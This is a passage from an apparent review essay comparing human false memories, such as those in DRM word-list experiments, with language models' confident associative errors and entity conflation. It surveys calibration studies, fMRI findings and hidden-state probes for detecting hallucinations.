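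They divided the questions into five groups by this score. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and their average rating rose with the strength of the association, as did the share of the ten answers that agreed. This is weak evidence of a problem, because models may also be right more often when the association is strong. Comparing right and wrong answers within each group gives better evidence. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

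Wang and colleagues also controlled the association directly. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose to 0.9, although the training texts contained no false statements. The same happened when they trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the invented facts.

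A simplified version of their example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people whose surnames end in "kov" were born in Russia, and a model has learned this rule but nothing about the individuals. It gives "Russia" a 99% probability for each person. This is perfectly calibrated, since the answer is right 99% of the time. But the one wrong answer has the same confidence as the 99 right ones, so the AUROC within this group is 0.5.

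Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of learning methods. To generalize well, a method has to learn such regularities, and it then makes confident predictions even about cases it has never seen. A method that only memorized its examples would be easy to check for errors but useless for new cases.

### Why repeated errors escape semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors. It measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning, and a large difference suggests an error. An associative error may appear in every sample, in which case the measure would miss it.

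Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested four open models on trivia and science questions, and got these ranges of AUROC:

| Signal | Errors repeated every time | Errors that varied |
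|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own true/false judgment | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

For the last row, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True".

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on varying errors and the worst on repeated ones. Its failure on repeated errors follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose them. If every sample gives the same answer, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible level of suspicion. A repeated error can therefore tie with a correct answer, but never look more suspect than one. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if 80% of correct answers also had an entropy of 0, the AUROC would be 0.40. (Some versions of the method also take the probabilities of the sampled answers into account, so real values can be a little above 0.5.)

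The drop for the other two signals is more informative because neither depends on repeated sampling. Errors that a model always repeats also tend to have high token probabilities, and the model is worse at rejecting them when asked directly.

Repeated errors may have causes other than association. Tan and colleagues did not measure association or settle on a cause, though they mention common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. We might expect more overlap if most of these errors came from associations common in training text across models. But the 70B model is much larger and may have known more of the answers.

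A model doesn't always repeat its associative errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, consistency across five answers distinguished associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62, so the errors must have varied slightly more than the correct answers did.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model might be confident in a wrong answer because it learned a false fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such cases by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then asked the same questions after a different introduction. One introduction imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another, which contained a few spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test.

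Some of the answers became wrong. To decide which of these errors were "certain", the researchers found the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of wrong and right answers. They did this for the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead in probability over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. In the main comparisons, between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the cut-off.

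On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B repeated its high-certainty errors across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. The two sets of errors overlapped by 27%, measured as shared errors divided by errors in either set, while random sets of the same size overlapped by under 4%.

The odd introductions are a weakness because they might lead a model to imitate a poor student. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the test in *HACK* with 56 prompts that were more ordinary, such as requests for clear and accurate answers. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors were still made with certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

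Several of the printed examples look like associative errors, although neither study measured association. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful responses. Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

*HACK* also checked whether the models had the relevant knowledge. It used steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to push it toward correct answers without supplying new facts. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions that a model had earlier answered correctly every time, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never got right. The difference supports the distinction between errors made despite having the knowledge and errors made without it, though most errors of both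 kinds remained.

The range of 9% to 43% is a share of the models' errors, and with ordinary prompts the models got only about 4% to 11% of the known questions wrong. Confident errors therefore affected at most about 5% of known questions. In one of the earlier tests, Mistral's answers also counted as "certain" from a token probability of only 0.5. Confident errors were a more severe problem after instruction tuning (the further training that turns a model into an assistant), when about 20% of Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

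*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts that a model has stored but cannot produce to the tip-of-the-tongue state in people. Models could sometimes recognize these facts among several options, and extra reasoning helped them recall them. The comparison fits the confident errors less well, because a person with a word on the tip of the tongue knows that the right word is missing, while these models gave a wrong answer with no sign of difficulty.

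### Errors that survive every rephrasing

Changing the prompt can make a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. In an October 2026 study, Kim and colleagues used this to separate errors that rewording can fix from those that persist. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several sets of instructions and five sampling settings.

With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors persisted through every variation. In another 62%, the model gave the right answer at least once. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent errors fell to 4%, mainly because the model now expressed doubt about many of the same questions. An error no longer counted as persistent if the model expressed doubt under even one variation.

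Under the answer-only instructions, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of persistent errors, about the same as for errors that rephrasing could fix. When the models could say "I don't know", the miss rate rose to 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained. The detectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

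Giving a model the option to express doubt therefore exposes many errors with little effort. The few errors it misses are, almost by definition, the ones with the least visible doubt. Kim and colleagues did not test whether strong associations cause these remaining errors. Detectors that read the model's hidden states did better on them than detectors that relied on its wording.

### Is stated confidence any better?

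Stated confidence, which Cheang and colleagues did not test, matters because users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities. In small models, it is close to useless for detecting errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

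Larger models do better, with large differences between them. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81, while the same answer with 30% confidence adds 0.09. Someone who guessed among the four options and always reported 25% would average 0.1875.

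Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, largely because it was overconfident about spatial puzzles and questions such as which word comes fifth in a chapter of a famous novel. Recognizing that a question is unanswerable is easier than recognizing that a familiar answer is wrong, and most models reported about 25% confidence on questions that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place and time.

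In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the 11 models they tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one task, a model guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, the models reported an average chance of 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%.

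Michael and colleagues explain that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. A model can at least detect that a margin of one year is narrow. A question about Obama's birthplace contains no similar sign that "Chicago" is a likely mistake, so confidence probably adjusts even less.

Tests of more recent models also show that confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read charts and to answer questions about folders of financial documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported almost identical average confidence (97.9 and 97.8 out of 100), but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. Six models answered 82.9% to 89.4% of the document questions correctly when the folder held only relevant files, but 67.5% to 80.5% when it also held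 irrelevant ones. Sánchez warns that a model can report the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by estimating 10.3% for every conjecture. These estimates were forecasts about future work, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence in a remembered fact.

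None of these four studies separates questions that have a strongly associated wrong answer from other questions. A model with a good Brier score could still be badly overconfident about associative errors if they were a small part of the test, just as an AUROC of 0.80 can conceal one of 0.49. The most direct evidence is Wang and colleagues' finding that models' stated confidence, including GPT-5's, rises with the strength of the association.

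### How the results compare with those from people

A model's token probabilities are almost no help in detecting its associative errors. People's confidence can be misleading, since across typical unstudied words, higher confidence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54). These two results measure different things, so they don't show that people's confidence is a worse guide than a model's.

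Cheang and colleagues compared associated errors with correct answers to other questions. The nearest human equivalent compares lures that people falsely recognized with studied words that they correctly recognized. People's confidence was slightly informative in that comparison, since it was about seven points higher for the studied words. The negative correlation appears only among the lures.

No study seems to have made this second comparison item by item for language models. Wang and colleagues came closest. They grouped questions by strength of association and measured confidence in each group, but they defined the association by the answer the model gave, right or wrong, rather than by a tempting wrong answer chosen in advance. They also did not report whether models were wrong most often on the questions they answered most confidently.

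A closer copy of the human experiments would use questions that have a known lure, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, and matched questions that have none. Researchers would put them to many models, because a single model's greedy answer to a question is either right or wrong. They could correlate average confidence with average accuracy across the questions of each type. Koriat's work on people suggests that the most popular answer would get the most confidence even when it was wrong. If confidence is measured by self-consistency within one model, this is true by definition, because the most popular answer is the one the model repeats most often. Researchers would therefore need to test stated confidence.

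## Can brain activity or hidden states expose what confidence misses?

Brain activity and hidden states both contain some information about errors that confidence misses, but not enough to show reliably whether a particular memory or answer is true. In people, parts of the visual system respond a little more to things a person saw than to similar things they only think they saw. In language models, probes of hidden states catch some of the wrong answers that a model gives every time it is asked. Both signals may depend on something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether the person has seen an image before or whether the question is easy.

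### A trace of having seen something

Because true memories contain somewhat more sensory detail than false ones on average, they might reactivate more of the brain's sensory areas. Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, tested this with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They analyzed data from 12 students, who studied abstract shapes in sets of nine variations on a theme. The test mixed studied shapes, unstudied variations from the same sets and entirely new shapes.

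The students answered "old" to 63.7% of the studied shapes, 55.6% of the related lures, and 26.2% of the new shapes. From these averages, d′ is about 1.0 for telling studied shapes from new ones, but only 0.2 for telling them from lures. Confidence did not help, since students gave "sure" responses to 48% of the studied shapes and 46% of the lures.

In the scans, early visual areas, which process simple features, were more active when students correctly recognized a shape than when they falsely recognized a lure. Later visual areas, which process whole objects, responded in both cases.

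However, the early areas were about as active for studied shapes that students wrongly called new as for those they recognized. The activity therefore seems to show that the shape had appeared before, whether or not the student remembered it. Slotnick and Schacter attribute it to priming, a change in how the brain processes a repeated stimulus that does not require awareness. In a second experiment with 12 other people, activity was again similar for recognized and forgotten shapes, but there were no lures, so the experiment did not retest the difference between true and false recognition.

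If this explanation is right, people have some information about which shapes they saw but make little use of it when they answer. The signal is also useful only in limited cases, because priming depends on seeing much the same image again. Slotnick and Schacter note that earlier studies did not find the signal when people studied pictures and then saw words as cues. Nor could it arise when someone falsely recalls "sleep" without any cue, because no stimulus is repeated.

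### Equal confidence from different regions

Kim and Cabeza (2007), in *Trusting our memories*, asked whether confident true memories and confident false ones involve the same brain regions. People read short lists of words from a category, then took a recognition test in the scanner and rated their confidence. When people correctly recognized a word, higher confidence was associated with more activity in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. When they falsely recognized a lure, higher confidence was associated with more activity in frontal and parietal regions. These regions still distinguished true from false recognition when Kim and Cabeza compared only the high-confidence answers.

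Some researchers conclude that confidence in true memories comes mainly from recollecting the event, while confidence in false ones comes mainly from familiarity. Two answers with the same confidence rating could therefore have different causes, and a brain scan might tell them apart even though the rating can't.

The difference in hippocampal activity may not help identify the most vivid false memories. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026) reanalyzed Kim and Cabeza's confidence ratings and estimated that false recollection of the lures was effectively zero. People accepted lures because they seemed familiar. On standard DRM lists, by contrast, Brainerd's model attributes most false recognition to phantom recollection, a vivid illusion of remembering. The reanalysis predicts that when false recollection is common, the hippocampus will be active in both true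 and false recognition, so the difference would disappear in the cases where it would be most useful.

Using DRM lists, McDermott, Gilmore and colleagues (2017) found that a network of parietal regions responded similarly to studied words and to lures that people accepted as studied (*The parietal memory network activates similarly for true and associative false recognition*). This network seems to track whether a word feels old, which is also what a confidence rating measures.

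### Predicting which lists will mislead people

In *Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories*, Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues (2016) investigated whether the errors stem from how the brain represents meaning. In the scanner, 18 people saw the words from 40 four-word DRM lists and the 40 lures. They judged whether each word was more related to "manmade" or "natural", without trying to remember the words.

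For each list, the researchers correlated the pattern of brain activity evoked by the lure with the pattern for the four list words combined. They subtracted the lure's average correlation with unrelated lists to measure how much its representation overlapped with its own list. They then searched the brain for places where lists with greater overlap had higher rates of false recognition in published norms. They found only one, in the left temporal pole, a region at the front of the temporal lobe that many researchers consider a hub for word meanings.

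The same 18 people had taken a memory test on these lists 21 to 239 days before the scan. Each person's pattern of overlap predicted their own confident false memories better than it predicted other people's, even after the researchers controlled for the published rates. So differences in how people represent meanings seem to affect which errors they make.

These scans, taken weeks or months after the memory test, measured how a person represents related words. They can't be used to distinguish a true memory from a false one, because greater overlap also predicted better memory for the words that were on the list. Like backward associative strength, overlap shows which lists are likely to mislead people, but not whether "cold" was on the list they studied.

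The correlations don't show whether the temporal pole helps cause the errors. *False memories in forensic psychology* (2024) describes three studies in which researchers stimulated the area around the temporal pole by passing a weak electrical current through the skull. One form of stimulation substantially reduced false memories, which suggests that the area contributes to them.

### What recurs across studies

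An fMRI experiment compares brain activity at many thousands of points in a small group of people, so some of the differences it finds will not appear in other experiments. Kurkela and Dennis (2016), in *Event-related fMRI studies of false memory*, combined the locations reported in 28 experiments to see where they coincided more often than by chance. False memories consistently involved parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. No analysis found a common cluster in the medial temporal lobe, where Kim and Cabeza had found their signal for confident true memories.

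This means researchers can't treat medial temporal activity as an established marker for telling true memories from false ones. Kim and Cabeza's result may still be right, because few experiments separate answers by confidence, and a method that combines reported locations can miss a small effect. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020), a legal review, also finds mixed support for the idea that true memories reactivate sensory areas, and it describes considerable overlap between the networks for true and false memories as a "ubiquitous" finding.

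### From a group average to one witness

Even a difference that did recur might be useless for judging a single memory. The following calculation uses trial counts close to those in Slotnick and Schacter's experiment, but the size of the effect is invented.

Suppose that the response in a brain region varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and that it averages 0.2 higher for true recognitions than for false ones. Each of 12 people contributes 60 true recognitions and 52 false ones. If the effect is the same in everyone, the standard error of the group difference is

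√(1/60 + 1/52) / √12 ≈ 0.055

The difference of 0.2 is more than three and a half times its standard error, so a researcher would report it as clearly significant. But the response to a single true recognition would be larger than the response to a single false one only 56% of the time. Researchers can detect the difference by averaging more than a thousand trials, but a court can't do that with a witness's memory of one crime.

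In the laboratory, the experimenter knows which shapes were on the list and can compare many true and false memories from the same person, but nobody has a set of verified memories of a crime with which to calibrate a scan of a witness. If the early visual signal reflects priming, it would also be unreliable evidence of where the witness had seen something. A suspect's photograph might produce the signal because the police had shown the witness the same photograph before.

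A court might also want to know whether a witness is lying or mistaken, but higher brain activity than for true memories could mean either. Toglia and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure activity in the prefrontal cortex while people took a DRM test and, in one phase, lied about the lures. False memories and lies both produced more activity than true memories, although all three involved many of the same regions. Toglia and colleagues leave open whether false memories or lies have any neural marker.

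*Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory* compared 49 studies of deception with 28 of false memory and found brain regions that were more active during deception. It presents this as some evidence that fMRI can distinguish the two, and argues that researchers must establish that it can before courts use it to detect lies. The false-memory studies had only about 17 participants each (484 in total), and a difference between two groups of studies doesn't show that fMRI can tell whether one person is lying or misremembering.

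Electrical recordings come closer to classifying individual memories. *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories* reports that, in two large datasets, recordings made just before people said a word aloud differed between correct and false recalls. The researchers could also use the recordings to predict, better than chance, which context the word came from. This is promising for detecting words that a person encountered on another occasion, but it is less clear how it would help with a lure such as "sleep", which may never have appeared on any list.

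### How to train and test a probe

Researchers can collect far more data from a model than from a person in a scanner. They can record every number in its hidden states, ask it thousands of questions and check each answer. The claim that hidden states reveal falsehoods became prominent in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their detector, SAPLMA, is a probe on the model's hidden states. The title overstates what a probe can show, since lying requires an intention to deceive.

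Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gives a clear example of the method:

1. The model answers several thousand questions, and a program compares each answer with the known correct one.
2. For each answer, the researcher takes the hidden states at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averages them over the answer's tokens. This gives one vector, h, of about 4,000 numbers.
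3. Logistic regression finds a weight for each number (together, the vector w) and a constant b, so that the score m is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones:

   m = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

4. The researcher applies the finished probe to answers that it did not train on, and computes the AUROC.

A probe with 4,000 weights can fit accidental features of its training examples, so it must be tested on questions left out of training. Wang divided the questions into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Wang kept all questions about the same document in one part. When questions about the same document were allowed in both the training and test data, the AUROC rose by up to 0.03 because the probe could learn about particular documents.

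### Wrong answers repeated eight times

Most of Wang's questions came from FinQA, a set of questions about company filings. The model finds one to three numbers in an extract from a filing and calculates something from them, such as a percentage change. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong.

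Wang compared the probe with signals from the model's output: token probabilities, and the model's own true/false judgment of its answer. The table gives the AUROC for confident FinQA answers only:

| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

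On a second set of financial questions, TAT-QA, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.71 and the best output signal scored 0.59 to 0.63. Each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, too few to establish that the probe was better for two of the three models. Across both sets, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 and the output signals 0.55 to 0.63.

On FinQA, the probe detects some errors that the output signals miss. Of the 5% of Qwen's confident answers that the probe rates as most suspect, about 79% are wrong, compared with 23% of confident answers overall. A company that checked only this 5% would find 17% of the confident errors. If it checked the most suspect 30%, it would find 60% of them, but more than half of the answers it checked would be correct.

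Another result suggests that much of the probe's success doesn't come from recognizing false answers. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it still reached 0.625. Even a random network produces different vectors for different texts, so a probe can learn which kinds of wording tend to go with errors. Wang therefore compares the probes with about 0.63 instead of 0.5. This baseline comes from a pilot with 800 questions and covers confident and unconfident answers together, so it is only a rough guide for the confident ones.

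Second, the probe did nearly as well before the model had written any of its answer. The middle column of the table shows results for hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong. Including the answer added 0.04 for two models and almost nothing for Llama. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the question's difficulty, just as a subject's popularity could predict many errors in Cheang and colleagues' experiment.

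The probe's advantage also depended on the kind of error. It was largest when the model had found the right numbers but combined them wrongly, or had given an answer with the wrong sign. It was smaller when the model had missed a number it needed, for example by using the figure for another year. Picking a similar but wrong item is closer to an associative error, so the FinQA results may overstate how much probes would help with associative errors. On errors that Cheang and colleagues classified as associated, their best probes reached only 0.63 to 0.69.

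A probe also has to be retrained for each task. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, the AUROC fell by about 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually did worse than the output signals it was supposed to improve on. Both datasets consist of numerical questions about financial documents, so a general signal of falsehood should have worked on both.

### Which detectors still work when the answer isn't in the prompt?

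Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that many published successes in hallucination detection come from the way researchers built their tests. They evaluated 22 detection methods on six sets of questions, using Llama-3.3-70B for the full comparison and 11 other models for a few of the methods. Four of the six sets put a correct answer and a hallucinated one into the prompt, so a detector can exploit differences in their wording.

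To measure this problem, they built a baseline that compares only the words of the answers. On HaluEval, a widely used dataset, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98. Their probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in a model's hidden states between layers, scored 0.96 on the same dataset. When the model had to write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

The other two sets contain freely written answers that experts or another model judged afterwards. DRIFT and the 2023 probe SAPLMA both reached 0.91 on one of them, HaluBench, and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Several other published detectors scored 0.62 to 0.67. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to documents supplied with the question, DRIFT and SAPLMA scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

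Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only these two kinds of probe are consistently reliable, but some of their figures conflict. They put every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, while their full results list one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They say the wording baseline performs at chance on freely written answers, yet list it at 0.77 on HaluBench. If 0.77 is right, wording alone could account for much of the probes' success there, and DRIFT's advantage over the baseline would be about 0.14.

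The labeled answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth also date from 2024, before several of the tested models existed, so those models' hidden states must have come from processing answers that another system wrote. A good score then shows that the probe can judge a text, not that a model's hidden states differ when the model itself makes a mistake. Wang's experiment avoids this problem because each model's hidden states came from its own answers.

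Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to detect errors by measuring how much a model's hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, assuming that errors would vary more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the detector's AUROC was 0.27, far below chance, because hidden states varied less for confidently stated myths than for true answers. Koriat found something similar in people, who were more confident in a popular answer even when it was wrong. On questions that invite associative errors, a measure of consistency can therefore rate false answers as more reliable than true ones, whether it uses the model's words or its hidden states.

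DRIFT probes transferred as badly as Wang's. One trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that dataset and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five.

### Do these signals track truth?

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling what it knows about a subject, not whether the answer is true. The failure to transfer between tasks fits this view, because a signal of truth should not depend on the task.

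Wang's probes, however, detected some confident errors even on FinQA questions. These questions supply the relevant numbers, so it should matter little whether the model has learned facts about the company. Hidden states must therefore contain useful information besides factual recall. The probe also worked before the model answered, which suggests that some of this information is about how hard the question is. Like recall, difficulty doesn't directly show whether an answer is true.

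The brain signals have a similar weakness. Activity in early visual areas correlates with true recognition because people have usually seen the things they correctly recognize, and medial temporal activity may correlate with it because true memories usually involve recollection. Either signal could be misleading when a false memory is vivid or when someone has seen an image elsewhere.

But a detector of false memories has an advantage over a detector of false facts, because hearing "sleep" on the list can leave a trace in the person's brain that merely thinking of the word doesn't. Obama's birthplace depends on events outside the model. If the model had learned "Chicago" from many confident but mistaken texts, its hidden states might be the same as if the texts had been right. No probe could then find the error from the hidden states alone, and someone would have to check the answer against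 another source.

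## How do people and models attach details to the wrong source?

People usually work out where a memory came from by using the details that come back with it, and they go wrong when a memory from one source has details typical of another. Language models make a similar-looking error when they match a description to the wrong person, often despite having learned the fact that rules that person out. But the model's error seems to happen because one learned association outweighs another, rather than because of a mistake about where the information came from.

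### How people judge where a memory came from

The source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993, starts from the idea that memories carry no label for their source. Johnson and Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that people infer the source from whatever comes to mind, including colors and sounds, the time and place, and traces of their own thinking, such as the effort of forming a mental image. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of thinking. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures might conclude that it was on the radio rather than television.

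Most of these judgments are quick. If a person has a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, they normally accept it. In a slower judgment, the person also uses other knowledge, such as knowing that Frank was out of town that day. People tend to make this extra effort when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The quick method usually works, but some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. The rule that a vivid memory is probably real therefore produces both correct and incorrect judgments, much as a single criterion produces both hits and false alarms. People make more errors when two sources are similar, when they have little time, or when something distracts them during the event or the test. The monitoring step in activation-monitoring theory is this kind of judgment about a memory's source.

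### Heard or only imagined?

Reality monitoring is deciding whether a memory came from the outside world or from one's own mind. Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981 that people find this harder when the imagined event has the same sensory qualities as the real one. *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (Johnson, Foley and Leach, 1988) tested this idea with 24 students. Each student heard a woman say 15 words and imagined 15 others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the voice of a second woman, and the third in the voice of the woman they heard. In a surprise test, all the students classified these words and 30 new ones as heard, imagined or new.

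| Imagined voice | Old and new words told apart | Source correct, for words recognized as old | Imagined words called "heard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 84% | 89% | 12% |
| Another woman's | 77% | 78% | 17% |
| The speaker's | 80% | 62% | 44% |

The three groups recognized words about equally well, but students who had imagined the speaker's voice were not much better than chance (50%) at identifying the source. They called more of their imagined words "heard" (44%) than "imagined" (34%). Mistaking heard words for imagined ones was rare in every group (7% to 12%). This makes sense if imagining the speaker's voice adds sensory detail to the imagined words without taking any away from the heard ones.

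The groups had only seven to nine students each, but a second experiment found the same effect in 15 women who each imagined both voices. They identified the source correctly 75% of the time when they had imagined their own voice and 64% when they had imagined the speaker's.

People can also mistake a memory of recalling something for a memory of being shown it again. In Johnson, Taylor and Raye's *Fact and fantasy* (1977), students saw each word two, five or eight times and had to recall it two, five or eight times. The more often they had recalled a word, the more often they thought they had been shown it. The effect was weaker when they recalled words silently instead of writing them down. This may help explain why students in the 1995 word-list experiments had more vivid false memories after trying to recall a list. A student who had written "sleep" would have a real memory of writing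 it, which they could mistake for a memory of hearing it.

The students could partly tell the two kinds of event apart. Extra recalls of a word raised their estimates of how often they had seen it, but raised their estimates of how often they had recalled it by more. If memory held only one count or strength for each word, both estimates would have risen equally.

### Memories made from parts of other memories

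A man who has just met Mr. Gillcrest and Mr. Rosemond might call one of them "Mr. Rosecrest". *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) uses this example to introduce memories that combine parts of two real ones. In the paper's last experiment, 48 students studied six drawings of faces for 30 seconds each. About 45 minutes later, they took a test that included faces with the hair and mouth of one studied face and the eyes and nose of another. The experimenters had warned them that some test faces would be very similar to the studied ones.

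The students accepted 71% of the studied faces and 52% of the recombined ones. They accepted only 19% of faces that had one studied half and one new half, barely more than the 13% for entirely new faces.

These rates count against a simple explanation based on familiarity. One studied half adds about 0.25 to a face's familiarity on the d′ scale. If a second half added the same amount, for a total of 0.5, students would accept about 26% of the recombined faces, but they accepted twice as many. Reinitz and colleagues conclude that memory stores the parts of a face somewhat independently, and that people can combine the parts wrongly when they remember.

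Recall errors support the same conclusion. In another experiment, 24 students memorized 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear". Thirteen of them recalled at least one sentence that combined nouns from two of the studied sentences, but the whole group produced only three sentences that combined a studied noun with a new one. A vague sense of familiarity can't easily explain this pattern, because the students had to produce the sentences themselves.

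In two of the face experiments, Reinitz and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Correct recognitions averaged 4.31 and 4.48, and acceptances of recombined faces averaged 3.59 and 4.19. The difference was statistically reliable only in the first experiment. Different students made different kinds of error, so the averages don't compare the same people, but many of these mistakes felt like real memories.

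### Knowing both facts and choosing the wrong scientist

Language models sometimes give one person an attribute that belongs to a similar person, an error known as entity conflation. One possible cause is that the model never learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ScientistQA, 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. The model must choose between the two names without web access.

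The researchers also asked the models about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. If a model answers both questions correctly but still chooses the wrong scientist, lack of knowledge is not an obvious explanation for the error. "Low" and "high" in the table refer to how much the model reasoned before answering.

| Model | Wrong choices, all questions | Both facts answered correctly | Wrong choices when both facts were correct | Share of errors with both facts correct |
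|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
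| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Gemini answered both factual questions correctly for nearly every pair, so most of its few errors had to fall in that group. Its 80% in the last column therefore does not mean that it was especially bad at using what it knew. The fourth column, which ranges from 2% to 34.5%, is a better measure of how often models failed to use what they knew. These figures may be slightly too high, since a model can get a factual question right by luck. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which makes its low error rate hard to compare with the others.

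More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek, had little effect on GPT-5.2 and slightly increased Gemini's. The large reductions resemble the difference between quick and slow source judgments in people. A model that writes out its reasoning can recall the decisive fact about each scientist separately and then compare the facts. Hu and colleagues did not examine the reasoning to see whether the models did this.

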